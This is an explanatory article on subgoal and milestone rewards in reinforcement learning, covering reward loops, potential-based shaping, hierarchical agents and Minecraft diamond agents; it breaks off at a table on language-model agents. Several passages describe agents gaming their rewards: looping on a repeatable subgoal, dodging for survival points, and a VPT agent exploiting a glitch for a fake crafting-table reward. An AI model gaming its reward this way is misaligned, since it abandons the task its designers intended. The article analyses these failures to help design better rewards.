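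### A reward that the agent can collect again

Suppose a subgoal pays 1 each time the agent arrives, and the agent can step off it and back on again. It then earns the reward every second step. With γ = 0.99, an agent standing on the subgoal can expect

0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

from going back and forth forever. A final reward R ten steps away is worth 0.99⁹R, or about 0.91R. So R must exceed about 54 before leaving becomes the better choice. A designer might think that a final reward of 10 makes the priorities clear enough, but this agent would never leave. To make it leave for a reward of 10, the designer would have to pay less than about 0.18 for the subgoal.

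As the discount factor γ increases, the final reward must be larger to make finishing the task worth more than repeatedly returning to the subgoal. With a two-step loop, the final reward must exceed about 12 at γ = 0.9 and about 504 at γ = 0.999. A longer loop lowers this threshold. If returning to the subgoal takes 20 steps, the loop is worth less than 5 at γ = 0.99, and a final reward of about 5 is enough.

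*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case. Reaching the subgoal gives a reward of 100, reaching the goal gives 10, and γ is 0.9. The agent can collect the subgoal reward at every step by walking into a wall, so staying there has a discounted return of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. More planning doesn't help, because staying is the best policy under this reward.

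They recommend small rewards for states that an agent can revisit. The rewards for OpenAI's agent in the video game Dota 2 fit this advice. The agent earned 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, which can happen only once per tower, but 0.006 for gaining gold.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested a repeatable reward on agents that had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the only opening in a wall or a line of lava. Finishing earned at most 1. One version added a bonus for every move towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, like the reward that made the bicycle circle. A round trip between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and repeating it forever is worth about 2.0. None of the 20 agents given this bonus learned the task.

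### Why h-DQN's controller cannot loop

h-DQN also pays 1 for a subgoal, but its controller can't profit from a loop because each attempt ends on arrival. If the explorer needs n steps to reach the subgoal, the attempt is worth γⁿ⁻¹ to the controller. That is 1 for arriving on the next step and about 0.91 for arriving on the tenth. The total never exceeds 1, and the only way to raise it is to arrive sooner.

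The meta-controller could still send the explorer back and forth between two ladders, but it would earn no game points for this. A detour also delays later rewards by one choice, so going to a useless ladder before the key lowers the key's value from 100 points to 99. This small penalty favours going straight to the key. If a designer also rewarded the meta-controller for reaching subgoals, it could again collect rewards by alternating between the ladders.

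The protection depends on using the reward r alone as the learning target on the step when the controller reaches its subgoal, which is easy to get wrong in code. The training loop in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* ends the attempt on arrival, but the printed learning target is r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′; g) at every step, including the last. Taken literally, this formula adds an estimate of what the controller would earn by continuing to pursue a subgoal it has already reached. The controller never acts in that situation, so the estimate would be untrained.

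### Subgoals that pay only once

A flat agent can avoid the loop too, if its subgoals are one-way. Zhai and colleagues studied how much such subgoals help when the agent receives their rewards directly. They measured this with value iteration, a planning method that assumes the program already knows where every action leads. The program starts with a value of zero for every state and updates all states together in repeated sweeps:

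V(s) ← max [r + γV(s′)]

Here the maximum is over the available actions. When the only reward is at the goal, the first sweep gives a positive value to states one step from the goal, the second to states two steps away, and so on. In the 4 × 4 maze, the start is eight steps from the goal, so the program needs eight sweeps before the agent can choose the right direction from there.

Two one-way subgoals on the route reduce this to three sweeps. Values now spread backwards from each subgoal as well as from the goal, so the agent can find its way once they cover the longest gap, which is three steps. By the same rule, a 20-step corridor with a subgoal at every fifth step needs five sweeps instead of 20.

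In this maze, the shortest route is still the best one when subgoals are rewarded. Every successful route passes through the same subgoals in the same order, so all of them collect the same subgoal rewards. The agent can earn more only by arriving sooner.

The theory counts sweeps, which measure computation rather than exploration, and it assumes a deterministic environment. Zhai and colleagues classify Montezuma's Revenge as a task with a fixed order of subgoals, because the player needs a key before opening a door, but they warn that their theorems may not apply directly to it. They therefore also trained agents that had to explore. In a larger maze with a single path, all 100 agents with subgoal rewards reached the goal after 36 episodes of Q-learning, compared with 10 of 100 without them. Each reward marker disappeared once the agent collected it, so the agent could see which ones remained.

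#### Several routes to the goal

When routes pass through different subgoals, even one-way rewards can change which route is best. Zhai and colleagues used another grid in which three routes led to the goal, each blocked by locked doors. The agent earned 2 points for each key it picked up and each door it opened. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors.

With 10 points for reaching the goal and γ = 0.9, all 100 agents ended up taking 24 steps. With 1,000 points, they took 12.2 steps on average.

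The difference comes from discounting. Reaching the goal on step 12 instead of step 24 raises the discounted value of a 10-point reward from about 0.9 to 3.1, a gain of only 2.3, and the rewards for extra keys and doors on a longer route can exceed that. If the goal is worth 1,000 points, the gain is about 225, while the keys and doors on the 24-step route add only 12 points in total.

The agents learned to reach the goal long before they learned the shortest route. With the 1,000-point reward, all 100 reached the goal after 150 episodes of training, but they still averaged more than 19 steps after 750 episodes. Someone who only needs the agent to reach the goal may accept a longer route in exchange for faster learning. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, likewise warns that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which behaviour an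 agent prefers.

#### Pellets and survival in Pacman

A small Pacman game shows the difference between rewarding one-way events and rewarding every step. Pacman must eat all the food pellets without being caught by a ghost. Winning pays 10 and losing costs 10. Zhai and colleagues added four combinations of extra rewards, including none, and recorded how often the agent won:

| Extra reward | After 500 training episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
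|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Pacman can eat each pellet only once and has to eat them all to win, so pursuing the pellet rewards doesn't conflict with winning. These rewards made learning much faster but hardly changed the final win rate. The survival reward, by contrast, is dense, and ten steps of dodging the ghost earn as much as winning. The agent concentrated on dodging, left pellets uneaten and usually lost.

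Designers can keep an agent from collecting the same subgoal reward repeatedly by recording which subgoals have already been rewarded. *StructRL* (2026), a method for training robots on long tasks, rewards the robot for each subtask at most once, and only if it has completed all of that subtask's prerequisites. This rule doesn't control how the robot completes each subtask.

### A good subgoal reached by a bad route

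In the two-room world of Sutton and colleagues, the direct route to the hallway crosses a patch where each step gives a reward of −1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so a single step in the patch takes away more reward than the whole task can provide. The best route goes around the patch, takes 18 steps and has a discounted return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84.

Suppose an agent has two levels, and its lower level has learned to reach the hallway as fast as possible, ignoring the patch. The upper level trains on the true reward, so it learns that choosing the hallway loses points. It can stop choosing it, but the only way to the goal runs through the hallway. It can't make the lower level walk around the patch, because the lower level never learns that crossing the patch loses points.

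The loss is permanent unless the upper level can also choose primitive actions, which are single moves such as one step down. It can then find the detour, as the planner in the two-room experiment did. Dietterich reports a general proof by Sutton, Precup and Singh that learning still converges to the best policy if the primitive actions are available alongside the options. But he adds that the options are then not formally guaranteed to speed up learning, and may slow it down.

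h-DQN's meta-controller had no such fallback, since it could choose only among six objects. This did no obvious harm in the first room, where the game never deducts points. In a game that did, the controller could learn a costly route to the key and the meta-controller would be unable to change it.

#### Ending up in the wrong place

An option can also reduce the reward the agent collects after the option ends. In Dietterich's two-door room, the robot loses 1 point per move, and the rest of the route to the goal earns −2 from the upper door and −6 from the lower one. A robot one step from the lower door and three from the upper should use the upper door, for a total of −5 instead of −7. But if both exits earn the same pseudo-reward, it leaves through the lower one because it is closer.

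Dietterich calls the resulting policy recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask has the best policy for its own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. But it isn't the best overall policy that the hierarchy allows, which would be called hierarchically optimal. Setting the two pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6 would make the policy optimal in both senses, but to choose those numbers, the designer would already need to know how to finish the task from each door.

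*Reward Machines* (2020) found the same problem with an agent that must fetch coffee and take it to an office. The option for getting coffee always went to the nearest coffee station, even when another was closer to the office. Suppose the nearest station is 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and the other is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. The route through the second station takes 9 steps instead of 13, but the option takes the first route because it earns its bonus two steps earlier.

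This option was trained on the task's own reward as well as its bonus, so counting the rewards along the way isn't always enough. The upper level could choose only options, not primitive actions. In the experiments, this hierarchical method tended to learn faster at first than a method without options, but it settled on worse policies.

#### Keeping the task's reward inside the subtask

Sutton and colleagues proposed what they call reward-respecting subtasks. An option that runs for K steps tries to maximise

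r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹[r_K + z(s_K)]

where the r's are the task's real rewards and z(s_K) is a value for stopping in the state s_K. This stopping value is the estimated value of that state for the main task, with an extra bonus if it is the subgoal. The real rewards keep the agent out of the patch. The estimated value lets the agent tell a good door from a bad one, or a convenient coffee station from an inconvenient one, once the estimates are accurate enough.

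The option can even bypass its subgoal when doing so yields a higher return. In the second room, it returned to the hallway from nearby cells but went straight to the goal from cells closer to the goal.

The designer still has to choose the bonus, and if it is too large, the option takes the bad route again. With a bonus weight of 1, the option went around the patch. With 10, its behavior was in between, and with 100 it took the shortest path to the hallway. At γ = 0.99, arriving one step earlier is worth at most about 0.01 with a bonus of 1, but up to about 1 with a bonus of 100, as much as the agent loses by taking one step in the patch.

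The advantage also held in a larger world with four rooms, where the agent moved in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. Planning was faster with reward-respecting options than with options that took the shortest path or with two kinds of option that the agent discovered. Planning with primitive actions alone was also slower, but it eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value. Sutton and colleagues said this difference may not be meaningful.

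#### A loop that earns nothing

A two-level agent can also loop even when looping earns no reward. Dietterich described a version of the two-door maze in which the robot can move west, back into the first room. A programmer might naturally define the second room's subtask as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most of the room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot leaves. The upper level then has to choose the first room's subtask, which sends the robot back to the second room.

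The agent loses a point for every move, and the upper level learns this, but neither of its two choices leads to the goal. The simple fix here is to count only reaching the goal as success in the second room.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A flat agent can avoid these restrictions and still get help from subgoals. Ng and colleagues proved that one form of extra reward never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually expresses how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

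F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. So does every later potential except the last, which leaves a sum of γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the agent started, so the extra reward changes the return of every policy by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

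This removes the loop described at the start of the section. If the subgoal has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, stepping off the subgoal gives a shaping reward of −1 and stepping back on gives 0.99. A lap changes the agent's return by −1 + 0.99² = −0.0199, and endless laps change it by −1. Leaving for the goal also changes it by −1, so any positive final reward is enough to make the agent leave.

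Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward not of this form will, in some tasks, make a worse policy look best. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, as the one-way rewards were in the single-path maze. Someone who knows how the task works can check this, but only rewards based on potentials are guaranteed to be harmless in every task.

#### Turning subgoals into a potential

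To use a list of subgoals, a designer can let the potential rise each time the agent completes one. Ng and colleagues did this in a grid where an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a final cell, losing a point per step. If n is the number of flags collected and t is a guess at how many steps the task takes, their simplest potential was

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

The potential treats the task as five legs of equal length and assumes that the agent is halfway through the current one. If the whole task is estimated to take t = 50 steps, the potential is −45 at the start, −35 after one flag and −5 after all four. Each flag therefore earns a shaping reward of 10, and the last leg earns 5. The total is always 45, whichever route the agent takes. Both this potential and one based on a more careful estimate made learning substantially faster.

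Besides the subgoals, their detectors and any required order, the designer has to supply:

- a rough idea of how much each subgoal is worth, which here comes from the guess t
- a state that records which subgoals the agent has completed, since the potential has to depend on the state
- a list of every way an episode can end, so that the potential can be zero there.

Potential-based shaping makes a designer's mistakes less damaging, but the designer still needs to know just as much about the task. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential in its Q table instead of zeros. The potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state. If the designer badly misjudges t, the agent has more to unlearn, but the best policy stays the same.

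The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, which only someone who has solved the task would know. Some methods are designed to approximate it more closely with less human effort. *Reward Machines* calculates potentials from a diagram of the task's stages, such as having no coffee, having coffee and having delivered it. This helped in grid worlds but not in tasks with continuous movement. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds a potential from an ordered series of subgoals that a person provides.

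*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text, and keeps improving the potential during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee covers fixed potentials. Later work extended it to potentials that change over time.

Other designers give up the guarantee. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) does so for agents that browse the web, on the grounds that the true potentials are unknown. But the guarantee holds for any potential, including a poor one. Finding one that also speeds up learning is harder.

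*Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) uses potentials for a different reason. A planner that must travel from subgoal to subgoal may miss the best route if none of the nearby subgoals lies on it. The method therefore plans with subgoals but uses the resulting values only as a potential, so the agent can still take another route.

#### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how an agent behaves while it is learning. The potential must be zero at the end of every episode, so it is the same for good and bad endings. In the coffee task, all the other potentials are negative, so an agent that ends the episode by breaking a decoration earns an extra 0.9 or 1.0. Its total extra reward is still the same as for a successful delivery, so breaking things is never the best policy, but an untrained agent may find the decoration before it manages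 a delivery.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this effect with a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned about 0.5 extra reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Early in training, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often as those without it. Adding a constant to the potential can turn the reward for a fatal step into a penalty, but it then also penalizes the last step into the goal.

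How much the potential helped depended on how much its designers knew. Agents that used the straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, learned no faster than agents without shaping. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning in the lava task, but calculating it requires a complete map, which the agents never saw.

That speed-up matters because *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* argues that PPO, the learning algorithm these agents used, should gain little from potentials. PPO learns from sums of rewards, and the rewards a potential adds mostly cancel in a long sum. But PPO also gives weight to sums over short stretches of an episode, where the added rewards don't fully cancel, and this may be why the shortest-path potential helped.

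Some agents got stuck in loops even with the shortest-path potential. This happened in the task with a wall instead of lava, when the agent could see only a 5 × 5 area around it. The likely cause seemed to be that the potential gives a small reward for standing still far from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, but some agents still looped, so something else must be at least partly responsible.

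### Which failures a second level removes

A two-level agent avoids failures in which collecting subgoal rewards becomes more attractive than completing the task, because the upper level never receives those rewards. But it is more prone to failures in how it reaches a subgoal, because the lower level usually doesn't receive the task's reward. The table compares a flat agent that receives subgoal rewards on top of the task's reward with a two-level agent like h-DQN. It assumes the flat agent's subgoal rewards are not potential-based.

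| Failure | Flat agent | Two-level agent |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the same subgoal reward repeatedly | Possible if the subgoal isn't one-way | Removed if attempts end on arrival |
| Staying at a subgoal instead of finishing, as the robot arm did with the brick | Possible if the reward continues | Removed for the same reason |
| Taking a longer route to pass more subgoals | Possible if the final reward is too small | Removed, since extra subgoals earn the upper level nothing |
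| Pursuing a useless subgoal | Can become part of the final behaviour | Mostly removed, but costs practice time |
| Losing points on the way to a useful subgoal | Only if the subgoal reward outweighs the loss | Kept, unless the subtask includes the task's reward |
| Reaching a subgoal in a way that hinders the next step | Can correct itself once the agent has learned the next step | Kept, unless the stopping value reflects what comes next |
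| Satisfying a faulty detector, as with the flipped brick | Possible | Kept in the lower level, though the upper level can drop the subgoal |
| Having no sequence of subgoals that completes the task | Not a problem, since the agent chooses every action | Added, unless the upper level has primitive actions |

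## Minecraft's diamond and the milestones on the way to it

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a randomly generated world of blocks, gather materials and craft them into tools. Finding a diamond became a standard test for learning agents. In the usual version of the task, the agent earns a reward for the diamond and for each of 11 items on the way to it, though researchers usually call the reward sparse. The 11 items are hand-specified subgoals, and a flat agent receives the rewards for them directly. This arrangement is the most open to exploitation in theory, but agents have found little to exploit in practice.

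### Twelve items in a chain

Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, introduced the task and its rewards:

| Item | What the agent normally needs first | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Nothing | 1 |
| Planks | Log | 2 |
| Stick | Planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | Planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Crafting table, planks, sticks | 8 |
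| Cobblestone | Wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Stone pickaxe | Crafting table, cobblestone, sticks | 32 |
| Furnace | Crafting table, cobblestone | 32 |
| Iron ore | Stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | Furnace, iron ore, fuel | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | Crafting table, iron ingots, sticks | 256 |
| Diamond | Iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

The agent starts with no items in an unfamiliar world. An episode ends when it gets a diamond, dies, or has played for 18,000 steps (15 minutes). Each milestone is a subgoal that earns a reward only once, when the agent first obtains that kind of item.

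Guss and colleagues added the 11 smaller rewards because the task was so hard. Diamonds are 2 to 10 times rarer than other ores, and an agent acting at random almost never gets one. The researchers still described the task as having sparse rewards.

They were right to call the reward sparse in the sense that even a perfect agent receives one at only 12 of up to 18,000 steps. But the designers knew every stage of the solution, which the term doesn't reflect because it describes only how often the reward arrives. An equivalent version of Montezuma's Revenge would award points for each ladder and the rope as well as for the key.

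The terminology also varies. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) calls the same reward a "shaped milestone reward", and MineRL offers a version labelled "dense". According to an answer to forum user lugi7's question, *The difference between ObtainDiamondVectorObf and ObtainDiamondDenseVectorObf*, the dense version rewards the agent every time it obtains an item on the list, while the ordinary version rewards it once per item.

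The once-only rule is easy to break by mistake when implementing it. In another forum thread, *It seems the server is using ObtainDiamondDense env for evaluation*, users reported that the ordinary version was also giving rewards repeatedly, and a reply confirmed that this shouldn't happen. An agent could have earned more reward by gathering the same item again than by moving on to the next one, although nobody in the thread described this happening.

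### What the competition let people supply

The MineRL organisers wanted learning methods that would work outside Minecraft, so they restricted how participants could use their own knowledge of the game. In 2019, submissions couldn't include hand-written behaviour, but they could learn from more than 60 million recorded steps of human play.

The main track of the 2021 competition was stricter. It banned reward shaping, limited training to 8 million steps, and scrambled the observations and actions so that participants could not write rules about them (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022, *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*). The ban on shaping applied only to participants, since the organisers had already supplied the milestone rewards.

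These rewards were not enough. No team obtained a diamond in 2019, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The competition's first diamonds came in 2021, in a separate introductory track that allowed almost anything. Two teams did well in both tracks:

| Team | Score in the restricted track | Score in the open track |
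|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 23 | 646 |
| X3 | 77 | 442 |

In the open track, WinOrGoHome gave its agent 20 hand-designed actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and wrote a more elaborate reward. The agent found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes. It also trained on 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the limit in the other track, so domain knowledge alone doesn't explain its higher score. X3 wrote rules for every stage except chopping down trees, which its agent learned, and found diamonds in 10% of runs.

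Kanervisto and colleagues explain why learning was much harder than writing rules. To make a wooden pickaxe, the agent has to craft a table, put it down, look at it and choose the right crafting action. The agent needs to do this only once per episode, so it gets little practice, even though the reward comes immediately. A programmer can write the crafting step as a single if-then rule.

### DreamerV3

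*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, the first agent to find diamonds without human demonstrations or a curriculum. It learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions, and uses the predictions to practise.

It kept MineRL's 12 milestones and the once-per-episode rule, but every milestone gave a reward of 1. The agent also received −0.01 for each heart of health it lost and +0.01 for each heart it recovered. Hafner and colleagues didn't test whether these health terms helped.

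All ten trained agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and by the end of training they found one in 0.4% of episodes. Three other learning algorithms received the same rewards and never found a diamond, so the milestones alone don't explain the result.

Equal rewards make the agent's average return a poor measure of success at the actual task. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1, about three quarters of the maximum, while almost never finding a diamond. MineRL's steeper scale avoids this because the diamond is worth 65% of the 1,571 total. Kanervisto and colleagues say that the scale favours agents that get close to a diamond over agents that reliably collect early items, and that it is meant to prevent specification gaming. An agent that always gets as far as the stone pickaxe and furnace scores 99 on this scale, while one that finds a diamond in a tenth of its episodes and gets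 nothing in the rest averages 157.

Hafner and colleagues also changed the game's interface and rules:

- They adopted an earlier project's setting for breaking blocks, because an agent that picks actions partly at random struggles to hold a key down for long.
- They kept the jump key pressed for 200 milliseconds, since a single step was too short to trigger a jump.
- The original environment ended the episode as soon as the agent broke the diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond and earned the reward. They removed this rule.
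- They doubled the time limit to 30 minutes.

Crafting was already simple because MineRL provides it as a single action. The agent also saw how many of each item it held and the most it had held during the episode. These maximums showed which milestones it had already reached. Without them, the agent would have to remember its earlier milestones to predict whether collecting an item would earn a reward.

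"From scratch" therefore means that the agent learned without examples of human play. People still supplied the milestones and an environment in which it could learn to reach them.

### Could an agent learn from the diamond alone?

Hafner and colleagues didn't report results for an agent rewarded only for the diamond, which would have directly tested what the milestones contribute. With that reward, DreamerV3 would probably have learned nothing, since random play almost never reaches a diamond.

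Even a lucky find would have taught it little about the early game. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 steps. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, so from the start of the episode, a reward of 1 that far away is worth

0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³²

That is far too small to affect whether the agent chops down a tree. With a milestone for the first log, chopping one down soon earns a full point.

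Results from other tasks also support this. With the same settings, DreamerV3 averaged 1,852 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 0 on Pitfall, where nobody had added milestones. Those games differ from Minecraft in many other ways, so this is weak evidence. Guss and colleagues made a closer comparison in a simpler Minecraft task, walking to a point 64 metres away. DQN scored 0 out of 100 when it was rewarded only for arriving, and averaged 56 out of 164 when it was also rewarded at every step for getting closer.

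### A reward worked out backwards

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) aimed one item beyond the diamond, for an agent that could craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Their agent used a mouse and keyboard like a human player, so it had to drag items around in menus to craft anything.

The reward was designed by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe, which requires three diamonds and two sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and so on down to logs. The reward also covers other items that a sensible player would want, such as coal for fuel and torches for light.

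Unlike in MineRL, the agent could also earn rewards for more than one of the same item, for example for up to 8 logs, 20 planks and 11 cobblestones. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes a MineRL entry, also points out the problem this fixes. The agent needs several of some items, but under MineRL's rule it earns a reward only for the first.

An agent rewarded for every item it obtains might pile up planks instead of making a crafting table, so Baker and colleagues divided each item's reward by the number they wanted. All 20 planks together earn 1 point, the same as one crafting table. The full quantity of an item earns 2 points if the item needs coal and 4 if it needs iron. Each diamond earns 8/3 points and each diamond pickaxe earns 8, with no limit on either, so that the agent would keep getting them after the first.

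An agent trained from scratch, without prior knowledge, earned almost no reward from the milestones. Chopping a log takes 60 consecutive steps of attacking the tree, and an agent that attacks at random half the time manages this about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

The successful agent first learned to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, then trained further on videos of the early game, and finally learned from the reward. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%. When Baker and colleagues removed a penalty for drifting from the imitated behaviour, the agent learned to collect only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It probably forgot how to do the later steps before it could be rewarded for them.

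### Dreamer 4 and its list of instructions

Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), uses subgoals differently. It trained entirely on 2,541 hours of recorded play by people OpenAI had paid, without interacting with the game itself. It first learned a world model from the recordings, then learned to imitate the players, and finally improved by trial and error inside the world model.

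The designers defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log, placing a crafting table or using a stone pickaxe, and used events in the recordings to mark where players completed each one. Each task had its own completion reward. The agent received the current task as an input, so a person could tell it what to do next.

In the test, it followed a fixed sequence of 25 prompts:

1. **Wooden pickaxe:** mine 10 logs, craft 20 planks, craft a crafting table, place it, craft 4 sticks, craft a wooden pickaxe, use it.
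2. **Stone pickaxe:** mine 3 cobblestones, craft 4 planks, craft a crafting table, place it, craft 4 sticks, craft a stone pickaxe, use it.
3. **Iron pickaxe:** mine 3 iron ore, mine 8 cobblestones, craft 4 planks, craft a crafting table, place it, craft a furnace, craft 3 iron ingots, craft 2 sticks, craft an iron pickaxe, use it.
4. **Diamond:** mine diamonds, with no limit.

This is much more help than DreamerV3 received, since DreamerV3 had to discover the order and the quantities itself. Here a person wrote down both, as the expert did for Le and colleagues' agent in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent still has to do some steps without being told. For instance, when told to craft iron ingots, it has to place and fuel the furnace, which no prompt mentions.

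Two of the comparison agents had no task input, which helps show how much the instructions mattered. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 one-hour episodes in which each agent obtained the item:

| Agent | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no tasks | 33.8 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation with tasks | 86.5 | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
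| World model and imitation, no tasks | 77.3 | 38.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| World model and imitation with tasks | 97.3 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 succeeded in more than 90% of episodes for every item up to the stone pickaxe. Adding tasks to the agent with a world model raised its success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.1% to 16.9%, and practice inside the world model raised it to 29.0%. The tasks made the larger difference for the iron pickaxe, but only the agent that had practised found any diamonds.

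The comparison has two gaps. Hafner and colleagues didn't train an agent that practised inside the world model without tasks, so the results don't show whether practice could have made up for missing instructions. The agents with tasks also had both labels during training and ordered prompts during the test, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. Hafner and colleagues suggest discovering goals automatically as future work.

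Success rates from different projects aren't comparable. Dreamer 4's 0.7% comes from one-hour episodes with a mouse and keyboard, DreamerV3's 0.4% from half-hour episodes with simplified crafting, and VPT's 20% from ten-minute episodes after extensive practice in the real game. By October 2026, agents built on a Google model had beaten the game (*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, 2026).

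Within each project, success falls sharply between the iron pickaxe and the diamond. Baker and colleagues note that people often need more than 10,000 actions for this last stage, and none of the reward schemes has a milestone within it. A designer could add one for reaching a certain depth, since diamonds lie far underground. But an agent could earn that reward by falling into a cave, and it would not have to keep or use its depth as it must an iron pickaxe.

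### Why the milestones are hard to exploit

No agent in these experiments behaved like the circling bicycle, mainly because each milestone is rewarded only once, provided the code works correctly. The agent also has no reason to hold on to an item, as the robot arm held on to its brick, because the reward is for obtaining the item, not keeping it. For example, the agent can turn planks into a crafting table without losing the reward it received for them.

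The game's rules also limit what an agent can gain from detours. A diamond normally requires all the earlier items, so an agent can't earn much more by going out of its way to reach extra milestones. In Zhai and colleagues' grid with several routes, agents did earn more that way. Minecraft also keeps an inventory, so designers don't have to write a detector to recognize milestones from pixels.

These protections have exceptions. Baker and colleagues' agent without prior knowledge sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which requires no logs or planks. That earned the stick reward but brought the agent no closer to a pickaxe, which also requires planks. *EviCraft* (2026), a test with 22 Minecraft milestones, counts later milestones even if the agent has missed an earlier one, because an agent can make real progress by finding items such as iron in village chests.

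In the clearest case of exploitation, an agent in the VPT project used a glitch to earn the reward for a crafting table without making one that worked. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the incident and explains that the trick earns a reward immediately but leads to a much lower total, because the agent can't go on to make more advanced items. In Baker and colleagues' reward table, a fake crafting table earns at most 1 point, while the items from the wooden pickaxe to the iron pickaxe are together worth 20. That difference discourages the trick only if the agent already has some chance of making the later items. Baker and colleagues thought the model trained on early-game videos did better partly because it knew more about gathering materials and making tools.

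Even without a glitch, a milestone can encourage the wrong behavior. Baker and colleagues called their own reward "still sparse and, in some cases, even deceptive". Once an agent has made a wooden pickaxe, it can earn the cobblestone reward fastest by digging straight down and leaving the crafting table behind. But it needs a table again to make the stone pickaxe, so it would do better to spend a few seconds picking up the old one first. The robot arm had the same problem when its grasp didn't suit stacking.

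VPT's best agent learned to return to crafting tables it had placed. Dreamer 4's agent doesn't need to return to them, because its hand-specified sequence of subgoals includes crafting a new table before each pickaxe.

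## Milestones for language-model agents

A language model could probably write a list much like Dreamer 4's 25 prompts, because its training text contains many explanations of how to make a pickaxe. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write subgoals and rewards for other agents. More recently, they have used milestones to train language models that act as agents, for example by browsing websites or fixing software.

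### Language models as authors of goals and rewards

Two early projects tried this in Minecraft, where people had chosen the standard 12 milestones by hand. In *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues had a language model write the reward function as Python code from a description of the task and what the agent could observe. The model also checked the code for mistakes, read records of failed attempts and suggested changes, such as a penalty for going near lava. People still described the task but no longer wrote each term of the reward.

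DLLM, an agent from *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), used a language model, rather than a person, to propose subgoals based on a description of the agent's situation. The agent practised inside a learned world model, as DreamerV3 does, and earned extra reward when an event there matched a subgoal in meaning. The extra reward for a subgoal shrank as the agent became familiar with it, which discouraged the agent from repeating easy ones.

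By 2026, the agent was often a language model too. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, from March, presents a training method for web agents called MiRA. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, introduced BEACON in May. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, introduced the method of that name in August. They got their milestones from different places:

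| | Candidates | Detector | Reward size |
|---|---|---|---|
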